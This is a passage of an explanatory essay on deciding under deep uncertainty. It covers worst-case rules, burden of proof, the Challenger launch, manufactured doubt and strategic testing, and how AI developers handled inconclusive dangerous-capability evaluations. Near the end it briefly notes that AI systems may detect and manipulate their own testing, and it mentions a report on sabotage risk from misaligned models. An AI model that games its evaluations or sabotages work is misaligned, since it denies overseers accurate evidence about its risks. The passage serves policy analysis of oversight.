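The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the one-trial default could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. The sponsor would still have to prove that the drug works, because the statute has not changed. Legal experts told STAT that it was unclear whether the agency could abandon the two-trial standard altogether.

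Both documents were issued as drafts, and the FDA's page for the June guidance marks it "not for implementation". The comment period closed in September, but *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a column in the trade publication Clinical Supply Leader, still described the guidance as a draft on 3 December 2026. Makary and Prasad had left their posts by then. European regulators have accepted single trials with exceptionally compelling results since 2001, but in September 2026 leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a rigid default.

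## Can the rule be reversed by redescribing the choice?

Drug laws specify what a sponsor must prove and what happens if it can't. Many other decisions have no such statute, so someone has to describe the choice before anyone can apply a worst-case rule. The result can depend on which scenarios they list, how finely they divide them, which options they include and which one they treat as the default.

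### Adding a rival

Suppose the developer in the release example must either release the model without safeguards or hold it back. As before, maximin selects holding. A colleague then points out that a less careful rival may be waiting to take the lead, in which case holding would lead to a loss of 1,500.

| Option | Harmless, no rival | Dangerous | Harmless, rival waiting | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
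| Release | 100 | −1000 | 100 | −1000 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | −1500 | −1500 |

Maximin now selects release. The colleague has not said how likely the rival scenario is, and maximin doesn't require a probability. Minimax regret also switches to release, since the largest regret is now 1,600 for holding and 1,000 for release. So does the Hurwicz rule, because release now has both the higher best payoff and the higher worst payoff.

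Someone who prefers holding can reply with a scenario in which release causes a loss of 2,000, perhaps because criminals steal the model, and maximin then selects holding again. Each side can always name a worse scenario, so the exchange has no natural end.

Expected value depends on the list of scenarios too. Rowell notes that cost-benefit analysts have considerable discretion over which effects to identify and measure. But under expected value, a new scenario counts only in proportion to its probability. If the probability of danger is 20%, release is worth −120, so the rival scenario reverses the decision only if its probability is above 8%. Under Γ-maximin, with the probability of danger anywhere between 1% and 20%, the rival scenario reverses the decision only if the evidence allows it a probability above 8%.

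*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes the list of states as subjective, because it contains whatever the decision-maker believes could occur. People with something to gain may therefore try to influence it. In Sunstein's example, European farmers appeal to precaution against American competitors, who are more likely to grow genetically modified crops. The farmers' worst case is damage to health or the environment. Someone concerned about poor countries could instead point to the deaths that cheaper, healthier food might have prevented.

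### Two catastrophes in AI policy

Arguments about the pace of AI development often have this structure. Stewart uses them to illustrate deep uncertainty, because slowing research might help prevent human extinction or might delay large improvements in millions of lives.

The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, warned that people could lose control of civilisation. It asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Later that year, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that it was a category error to think AI would decide to kill humanity, and that the greatest risk was China achieving global dominance in AI.

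Neither document gives a probability for the catastrophe it describes. A government using maximin would slow down if it listed only the letter's scenario and speed up if it listed only Andreessen's. If it listed both, the decision would depend on which it thought worse, even if one was far more likely.

The letter asked for a verifiable pause that included all the key developers. This is a different option from one developer holding back alone, and it is less exposed to the rival scenario if the others comply.

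### Dividing scenarios and leaving out options

Splitting a scenario in two doesn't affect maximin if the payoffs stay the same, but a more detailed description usually changes them. Suppose the loss of 1,000 from a dangerous model is an average, and that nine dangerous models in ten would cause a loss of 500 and the tenth a loss of 5,500. Listing these as separate scenarios leaves the expected value of release unchanged but lowers its worst payoff to −5,500. Maximin then selects holding, even with the rival on the list.

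Supporters of release could divide the rival scenario in the same way. An analyst who assigns a single payoff to a range of outcomes has to average them somehow, so a decision that seems to use no probabilities may depend on unstated ones.

The choice between release and holding also leaves out the option of releasing the model with safeguards. That option would lose at most 200, even with a rival waiting, so maximin would select it. The argument about rivals therefore starts from a set of options that already excludes the best one.

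Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result under minimax regret, but not under maximin. The more powerful model had this effect in the earlier example.

### Changing the default at the Challenger launch

People's choices can also depend on what they take as the starting point. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a well-known experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone, 72% of subjects chose the certain option. When researchers told another group that 400 people would die under the first programme, which means the same thing, only 22% chose it.

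The burden of proof depends on a starting point too, and it seems to have shifted the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight. In testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the people involved described a teleconference on 27 January 1986 between NASA officials and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The engineers feared that cold would harden the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and make them too slow to contain the hot gas. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and inspectors had found jet-black grease behind some of them, a sign that gas had leaked past. The engineers recommended not launching below 53°F.

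NASA's managers disputed the evidence and doubted that cold was the cause, because gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F. When someone asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules.

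Thiokol's managers withdrew to confer, and one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then told NASA that the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart shortly after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show it was ready to fly, but this time "the roles kind of switched" and it had to prove the motor would not work. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held. The same inconclusive evidence would have postponed the launch under the usual burden of proof.

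Both sides could claim to be defending normal practice. The engineers took this to mean staying within the temperatures at which the shuttle had already flown, while Mulloy took it to mean keeping the existing launch rules. A rule that favors the status quo in a tie would not have settled which of them was right.

The reversed burden was one of several reasons for the launch. The Commission found that Thiokol's managers changed their position at NASA's urging to accommodate a major customer, and that the senior officials responsible for the launch never learned of the engineers' objections. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider.

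The Commission's own criticism of the burden of proof concerned ice on the launch pad. An engineer at Rockwell, the main contractor for the orbiter, had told NASA that serious damage was probably unlikely but that he could not prove it would not happen. The Commission found that ice did not cause the accident, but it thought NASA seemed to want proof that launching was unsafe.

### Pascal's mugging

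The engineers had evidence for their worst case, even if they could not quantify it. But someone can also try to control a decision with a scenario they have made up. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks the chance of repayment is one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal would lose one day and expect to gain 100, so he hands over the wallet.

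Bostrom's target is expected value. The mugger's offer would not persuade someone who used maximin, because the worst result of handing over the wallet is losing it, whatever reward the mugger promises. But if the mugger instead threatened to take away two happy days unless Pascal paid, maximin would require him to pay, however improbable the threat. Under expected value, with the same odds, the threatened loss would have to exceed 10 quadrillion days to justify paying.

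Someone who uses expected value can also become more sceptical as the claims grow. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue the dialogue with a Pascal who assigns lower probabilities to larger promised rewards, so that no single promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then invents a vast number of colleagues who all make the same promise. Pascal could make his probabilities fall even faster, but his only reason would be to keep his wallet. He does not have this defence under maximin, because lowering a probability has no effect unless it removes the scenario from the list.

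Less fanciful muggings are harder to dismiss. In Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect the fate of humanity.

### Setting a plausibility floor

An obvious defence is to ignore scenarios that are too improbable, but this would not prevent the reversal in the release example. Sunstein notes that even a strong precautionary principle needs some threshold of scientific plausibility, though he sets it very low. A probability threshold of one in a million would exclude Bostrom's mugger but not the possibility that a rival company takes the lead.

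Risk analysts call a risk below such a floor *de minimis*. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that these floors should not be part of a theory of how people should choose. Any exact number for the floor is arbitrary, as it was for the lexical rule. Peterson prefers a vague limit, but Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that a sensible limit also depends on how many people face the risk.

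Suppose officials in 1,000 towns of 10,000 people each ignore a one-in-a-million risk of death to each resident. The expected number of deaths is only 0.01 in each town but 10 in total, and if the risks are independent, someone will almost certainly die. Applying the floor to the whole population would avoid this mistake. But a regulator assessing a new chemical would then have to consider its long-run effects together with those of other chemicals that companies might introduce, which Lundgren and Stefánsson think no real regulator could do.

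A floor also gives people a new reason to divide scenarios finely. A 20% probability of danger might consist of 1,000 different failures, each with a probability of 0.02%. A floor of 0.1%, applied to each failure separately, would remove them all from consideration, and maximin would then select release. Hiller and Hasan make a similar point about a mugger who might knock Pascal out. Pascal should step back even though the chance of being knocked out in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible.

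Another objection concerns options that differ only in a minute risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine an analyst ranking playground paints by their health risks. If one paint adds a minute risk of cancer and the analyst ignores that risk, the analyst will rank that paint equal to one that is plainly safer.

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Martin Smith proposes a floor based on how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* objects that this version also treats the two paints as equal, and Smith defends his version in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. The analyst could avoid the problem by using very small risks only to break ties between otherwise equal options.

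Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) report in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* that Aven and Seif defend probability floors as useful for handling risk in practice. Floors do seem useful for screening out invented threats, if the analyst first combines the probabilities of similar harms. But even a rough floor requires some judgement about probability, so someone who is completely ignorant of the probabilities cannot use one.

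### Listing worst cases on both sides

Hiller and Hasan solve Pascal's problem by looking for similar possibilities under his other option. The mugger might reward Pascal for handing over the wallet, but a different stranger might reward him just as generously for keeping it. Pascal has no reason to think either more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out.

The developer can check the rival scenario in the same way, by asking whether release could lead to an equally large loss. For example, releasing the model might show a reckless company how to build something worse, also causing a loss of 1,500. The two options would then have the same worst payoff, and maximin would not favour either. If the developer broke the tie by comparing the second-worst payoffs, −1,000 for release and 0 for holding, it would hold the model back.

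This check stops people from winning by listing disasters on only one side, but not from exaggerating how bad those disasters would be. Hiller and Hasan's possibilities also cancel out only if they are about equally likely. They give the example of driving, which might improve the climate but is more likely to damage it, so drivers should not ignore the damage. If the developer has good evidence of a rival close behind and none that release would help a reckless company, it would be a mistake to treat the two scenarios as equally likely. Maximin cannot take this difference in likelihood into account.

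### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord offer a way to detect an unjustified preference for the status quo. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad and that reducing it would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Few possible levels of any quantity are better than their neighbours, so it would be a coincidence if the current level were one of them. Bostrom and Ord apply this test to people who oppose safe ways of raising human intelligence, most of whom would presumably also oppose lowering it.

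The test would have been useful on the night before the Challenger launch. The launch rules set a minimum temperature of 31°F, and the engineers wanted 53°F. A manager who opposed raising the limit, and would also have opposed lowering it, would have had to explain why 31°F was the right limit. The 24 successful flights would not have justified it, because the seals had been at 53°F or warmer on all of them.

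The test needs a quantity that can be moved in either direction, so it does not work for a choice between release and holding. A developer could use it to decide how many months to spend on testing. Someone can still defend the current level by pointing to the cost of changing it, which may be a good reason for the United States not to adopt the metric system. They can also argue that a change is too risky, but Bostrom and Ord accept this only if the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit. Under deep uncertainty, the parties may be unable to agree on whether it is. The test can show that nobody has justified a default, but it does not correct a biased list of scenarios or add a missing option.

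### Rules that ignore the order of the options

A committee chair can sometimes influence a decision by choosing which options the members compare first. Stewart discusses a condition called path independence, which prevents this:

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T))

Here S and T are two lists of options, and C(S) contains the acceptable options in S. The condition means that if a committee splits a long list in two, picks the acceptable options from each part and then chooses among those, it reaches the same result as it would by considering the whole list at once. It also implies that adding an option nobody would choose cannot change which of the others are acceptable.

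Maximin and Γ-maximin satisfy this condition because they score each option independently of the others. E-admissibility also satisfies it but often leaves several options acceptable, and the chair may still be able to influence the choice among them. Minimax regret and the two-step rule violate it. A developer worried about manipulation therefore has a reason to prefer Γ-maximin to the two-step rule, even though Γ-maximin can select an option that is not best under any of the open probabilities.

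Path independence does not prevent someone from leaving a good option, such as release with safeguards, off the list. It also does not limit the scenarios people can add, so adding the rival scenario can reverse the maximin choice even though maximin satisfies path independence.

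## Can an interested party manufacture the tie?

A party that knows a tie will be broken in its favour has a reason to create one. It can get the decision it wants by keeping the evidence inconclusive, without having to win the argument. The last section described how people can exploit a worst-case rule by redescribing the choice. They can also exploit it by influencing the evidence.

### Doubt as a product

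By the early 1950s, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 the main American cigarette companies replied with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers. They denied there was proof that smoking caused the disease and promised to pay for more research. No law required them to show that cigarettes were safe, so they could keep selling them while the question remained open. A 1969 memo at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described the strategy with the words "Doubt is our product." In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had denied the dangers for decades despite knowing about them, and had suppressed research.

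Opponents of a product can also manufacture a tie when doubt works against it. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a possible link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. The journalist Brian Deer later revealed that lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers had paid Wakefield, in total more than £400,000. *The Lancet* retracted the study in 2010, after the General Medical Council found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly.

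The lawyers had to prove that the vaccine caused autism, and the case collapsed after the legal aid authorities withdrew funding for lack of evidence. But an unproven suggestion was enough for the many parents who treated doubt about the vaccine as a reason to refuse it. Vaccine uptake among young children in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04.

### Designing the investigation

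An interested party can exploit a rule without lying or hiding results. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who must report everything an investigation finds but can choose what to investigate. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows this, and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

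Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants if an investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones, which is 30 of each. An implicated defendant is then guilty with a probability of exactly 50%, and the judge convicts all 60.

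The prosecutor has manufactured a tie. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge settles exact ties in the prosecutor's favour, but reversing that assumption would hardly matter. The prosecutor could implicate slightly fewer innocent people, which would raise the probability of guilt just above 50% and still convict almost 60 defendants. A higher standard of proof makes much more difference, as these figures for 100 defendants show:

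| Probability of guilt needed to convict | Innocent people convicted | Total convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, with ties going to the prosecutor | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 50%, with ties going to the defendant | Just under 30 | Just under 60 | Just over 70 |
| 75% | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 33.3 | 96.7 |

The prosecutor's success rate is the prior probability of guilt divided by the standard, so with a prior of 0.3 and a standard of 90% it is 0.3/0.9, or about 33%. A margin therefore protects the judge from a manufactured tie, unlike a pure tie-breaker.

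At the 50% standard, the judge gains nothing from the investigation, because she would also have reached 70 correct verdicts by acquitting everyone. If she sets a higher standard than her own preferences call for, the prosecutor has to produce better evidence.

The same is true of a regulator who uses expected value. Suppose half of all AI models are dangerous, and the regulator can only approve a model or hold it back. Approving a harmless model brings a gain of 100, and approving a dangerous one brings a loss of 1000, so approval is worthwhile if the probability of danger is at most 9.1%. In every 100 models, a developer who designs the test can pass all 50 harmless ones and five of the dangerous ones, which meets this threshold exactly. The gain of 5000 from the harmless models cancels the loss of 5000 from the dangerous ones. If the regulator insisted on a probability of at most 1%, only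 about one dangerous model in 100 would pass, and the average gain would be about 45 per model tested.

This is a reason to be stricter than an expected-value calculation would support, but only if the developer can produce a test that good and the regulator sticks to the stricter standard. If only weak tests are available, a strict standard mainly holds back harmless models. And once a test has put the probability of danger at 5%, approving the model looks worthwhile, and a developer who expects the regulator to give in has no reason to design a better test.

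Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if a receiver could commit to the sender's least favourite action whenever any uncertainty remained, the sender would have to reveal everything. This use of a veto as a bargaining position works only if some test can remove all uncertainty, and no such test exists for the safety of a drug or an AI model.

The party that already benefits from the default has an easier job than the prosecutor. A defence lawyer who controlled the investigation would do best to choose one that revealed nothing, and every defendant would go free. Cigarette companies were in a similar position, but they could not stop other people from studying smoking, so they had to keep producing evidence on the other side.

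In one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist trying to influence a rational politician does best by paying for either a completely revealing study or none at all. Yet they note that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry, and suggest that the audience may not be fully rational or that lobbyists may be unable to commit to not interfering with the results. Judge Kessler's findings fit the second explanation.

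### When silence means the worst

The prosecutor had to report the results, but a company may not have to. If it can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, assuming the worst about whatever it withholds can be the correct inference rather than a precaution. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981.

Suppose a developer has tested its model and knows that the probability of danger is 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%. The regulator considers these four results equally likely and knows that the developer has one of them. The argument then runs as follows:

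1. If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would assume the average, which is 9%.
2. Developers with results of 1% or 5% would do better to publish them.
3. Silence would then mean 10% or 20%, an average of 15%, so developers with a result of 10% would publish too.
4. Only developers with a result of 20% would have nothing to gain from publishing, so the regulator should treat silence as 20%.

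The argument fails if the developer may have no evidence, a case Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose that only half of developers have run the test, and those that haven't can't prove it. Developers with results of 1%, 5% or 10% still publish, but those with 20% stay silent, so they can't be told apart from developers with no result. The average probability of danger among silent developers is then 11.2%. Judging every silent developer by that average underestimates the danger from those hiding a 20% result and overestimates it for those with no result, whose average is 9%.

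If the regulator assumed 20% whenever a developer was silent, it would be wrong about four silent developers in five. The policy could still be sensible if testing is cheap, because it gives the developers it misjudges a reason to run the test, but if nobody knows how to run an adequate test, the policy only penalises them for a gap in the science.

A regulator can often restore the original argument by making sure evidence exists. If it requires developers to run a particular test, or to register tests before starting them, a missing result is much more suspicious.

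### Results that nobody can interpret

Cautious decision-makers are also vulnerable to deliberately unclear results. In *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2019), Dorian Beauchêne, Jian Li and Ming Li study a sender who faces a receiver using Γ-maximin. They find that the sender can often do better by leaving unclear how the evidence was produced than by using any clear test.

In the release example, suppose everyone agrees that the probability of danger is 2%, so plain release is slightly better than release with safeguards, by 78 to 74.4. A company that sells safeguards offers to test the model. Its test sorts models into two equally common groups, one with a 1% probability of danger and the other with 3%. The company reports the model's group as "blue" or "green" but doesn't reveal which probability each colour stands for.

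Whichever colour the regulator sees, the probability of danger could now be 1% or 3%. The lowest expected value is 67 for plain release and 71.6 for safeguarded release, so Γ-maximin selects the safeguards. The two-step rule selects them too, because each option is best under one of the two probabilities. The company has turned a settled question into a tie and is certain to make the sale. If it had explained the colours, the regulator would have required safeguards only half the time, and even the best clear test would have raised that to only 82%.

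The regulator can protect itself by deciding what to do before it sees the result. Releasing the model without safeguards, whatever the colour, guarantees an expected value of 78, and no other plan guarantees more. Xiaoyu Cheng proves a general version of this in *Ambiguous Persuasion: An Ex-Ante Formulation*. If a receiver using Γ-maximin chooses a complete plan in advance, a sender who uses the same rule gains nothing from ambiguity. This gives cautious regulators another reason to commit to their plans.

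### Making bad products unprofitable to test

The standard of proof also affects which products companies submit to the regulator. Suppose a drug trial costs $50 million and approval would bring $2 billion in profit. A company that knows its drug is useless might pay for the trial in the hope of a lucky result. If useless drugs pass 5% of the time, the company gains an average of 0.05 × $2 billion − $50 million, or $50 million. If they pass 1% of the time, it loses an average of $30 million. It breaks even at a pass rate of 2.5%.

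Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, derives the general rule:

Highest false-approval rate that deters bad products = cost of the trial ÷ profit from approval

This gives maximin a more useful role in drug approval. If companies had no say in which drugs the regulator saw, maximin would never approve any, because a harmful drug could always get a lucky result. But companies decide whether to apply. If the standard deters everyone who knows their product is bad, the regulator's worst outcome is no longer a harmful approval, so it can approve drugs that pass. Tetenov's 2014 draft, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, defends planning for the worst mix of applicants by pointing out that anyone could propose thousands of worthless ideas. It also notes that a regulator cannot observe the proposals its existing standard has deterred.

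A regulator who has a reasonable estimate of the mix of good and bad proposals should be somewhat more lenient. Tetenov's *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017) shows that this lets through some slightly harmful products but gives all the good ones a better chance of approval. The difference shrinks as the expected share of bad proposals grows.

The deterrent rate varies widely with the money at stake. Tetenov estimates it at 14.9% for an average drug, based on a trial cost of about $119 million and a profit of about $802 million, but at only 2.7% for a drug in the top tenth by sales. Neither figure depends on how much harm a useless drug would do, which was central to the calculations in the section on drugs.

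Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, calculate what a company could expect to earn by testing a placebo under three simplified versions of the American rules. They assume that the trials cost $50 million in total:

| What the regulator requires | Chance that a placebo passes | If approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
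| Success in two trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| Success in one trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The standard in the last row is looser than the agency's usual practice, although Bates and colleagues point out that the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful and one unsuccessful trial. They worry that much looser standards, such as those Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated for the deadliest diseases, would attract unpromising drugs. If a useless drug had a 27.9% chance of passing, a $50 million trial would pay off on average if approval were worth more than about $180 million.

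These figures probably overstate the temptation. They leave out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a doubtful drug. They also assume that the company knows its drug is useless, which companies seldom know for certain.

A standard can also be too strict. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models companies that choose both whether to run a trial and how large to make it. In the model, companies whose products are worse than existing ones stop applying once the standard reaches a critical level. Tightening it further cannot reduce false approvals, which are already zero, but it discourages companies with effective drugs that would earn little. The paper puts the critical level between 10% and 20% for a cancer drug with revenue of about $5 billion.

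The regulator may not notice this harm if it looks only at the drugs companies submit, because it will miss the effective ones they abandoned. Hossain and colleagues show that loosening the standard can even raise the failure rate among effective drugs in trials, because companies start testing drugs that are only slightly better than existing ones.

### Tailoring the standard to the applicant

A single cut-off cannot suit both a blockbuster drug and a drug for a rare disease. Bates and colleagues propose capping a company's profit according to the strength of its evidence. For example, the cap could be the cost of the trial multiplied by the likelihood ratio in favour of the drug. After a $50 million trial, a likelihood ratio of 40 would allow a profit of up to $2 billion. For a useless drug, the ratio averages no more than one, so the company could not expect to earn more than it spent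 on the trial.

This would require the regulator to limit profits, which the FDA does not do. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) develops a related idea, in which the regulator offers a menu of contracts with different statistical thresholds. If the menu is well designed, each applicant chooses the threshold that suits its product and so reveals what it privately knows.

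### Developers who test their own models

AI developers are harder to deter. Training a model can be very expensive, but the developer has already spent that money by the time it tests the finished model, so only the cost of the test can discourage it from testing a dangerous model in the hope that it passes. If a safety test cost $1 million and release were worth $2 billion, a developer that knew its model was dangerous would be deterred only if such models passed less than one time in 2,000.

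*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) considers a regulator that charges a fee for testing. In this example, a $49 million fee would raise the deterrent rate back to 2.5%. But it would keep out small developers whose harmless models earn little, and it would not deter a developer who wrongly believed its model was safe.

Cheap tests are also easy to repeat. Tetenov points out that if one trial of a useless drug isn't worth paying for, running several and picking the best isn't either, because the company pays for each. This protection disappears if repeating a test costs almost nothing. A dangerous model with a 2.5% chance of passing one test has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, conclude that the less it costs to test additional hypotheses, the more regulators should correct for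 the number tested. Regulators can make this correction only if developers disclose every test.

The developer's incentives also depend on who has the burden of proof. If a model can be released unless someone shows that it is dangerous, the developer gains nothing from looking hard for danger and benefits from a weak test. If the developer must show that the model is safe, it wants a test just convincing enough to meet the standard.

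Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, tries to counter the first incentive by promising "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk. But under version 3.4, which took effect in July, the company's own experts assess its models, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. A yearly outside review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but does not assess whether its conclusions were right.

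The policy also provides for outside experts to review Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic chooses the experts with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and they cannot have a financial interest in the company. A full review is required only if a report covers models that could automate AI research and its public version omits important information, although the trust can request one at other times. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

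*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent audits on similar grounds, because developers who judge their own precautions are also competing on speed and market position. It reports that, before release, British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed. This shows that outsiders can find problems developers miss or leave alone, but it doesn't show how often.

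Disclosure helps less if developers can choose what to disclose. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers may report selectively in model cards, the documents in which they describe their models and report test results. It suggests requiring model cards to be consistent with the model's licence and usage policy, with outside audits as a further check. A standard list of tests would also help, because readers would notice a missing result and could reasonably assume the worst about it, unless the developer had a credible reason for not running the test.

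Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, so even results reported honestly and in full may not settle the question.

Regulators should be equally careful with evidence from a developer's opponents. If a rule holds models back whenever the evidence is inconclusive, a competitor could delay a rival's release by paying for alarming but inconclusive studies. Regulators can ask the competitor, too, to register its tests, explain in advance what each result would mean, and publish every result.

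## What have AI developers done when tests could not settle the risk?

Leading AI developers largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release, and they have published rules for doing so. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework that December. Both list dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the safeguards a model needs once it has them.

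These rules work best when tests can show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Since 2025 the tests have often been inconclusive. The companies have usually responded by adding safeguards and releasing the model anyway, but in August and November 2026 they held models back.

| Date | Model | What was uncertain | Precaution | General release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Whether it could help people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction | Filters and stronger security | Yes |
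| July and August 2025 | ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 | Whether they could help a novice cause severe biological harm | Filters and monitoring | Yes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether it could do the work of a junior AI researcher | A published report on sabotage risk | Yes |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Whether it could hack well-protected systems unaided | A slowdown in development, then restricted access to hacking abilities | Yes, after 27 days |
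| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Whether it could replace rare experts in developing new weapons | A public version with stronger filters | Only as Fable 5.2 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's next models | Whether its filters against misuse would be good enough | A pause | No |

### The first precautionary safeguards

Anthropic's policy originally sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

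On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept ASL-2 safeguards.

Some of the new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Others made it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model without the classifiers. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, a change it described as a minor revision.

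OpenAI made a similar choice twice that summer, first for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, and then for the reasoning version of GPT-5. It treated both as "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that either model had reached that level. It trained the models to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations automatically and prepared to ban offenders.

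Both companies acted as if the worse hypothesis were true and released their models. The safeguards targeted a narrow range of requests, so most people could use the models normally. Anthropic (2026) later concluded that the ASL-3 measures had been feasible at a reasonable cost.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

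AI made no statistically significant difference to the main result. About 5.2% of the AI group (roughly four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (roughly five). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

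That range includes both a modest reduction and more than a doubling. So few people finished the core sequence that the main comparison could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of finding a significant difference. The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training, or about the much stronger models developers have released since.

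The trial's results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended. That month, Anthropic wrote that an extensive laboratory trial it had supported left the biological risk ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

### More thresholds become hard to rule out

The same difficulty arose in cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

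Anthropic's policy required that once a model could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the company make a detailed argument about the dangers of misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all this work, but conceded that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

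This precaution was less demanding than ASL-3. Anthropic had to explain why it thought the risk was under control, but did not have to treat the model as having crossed the threshold in every respect.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

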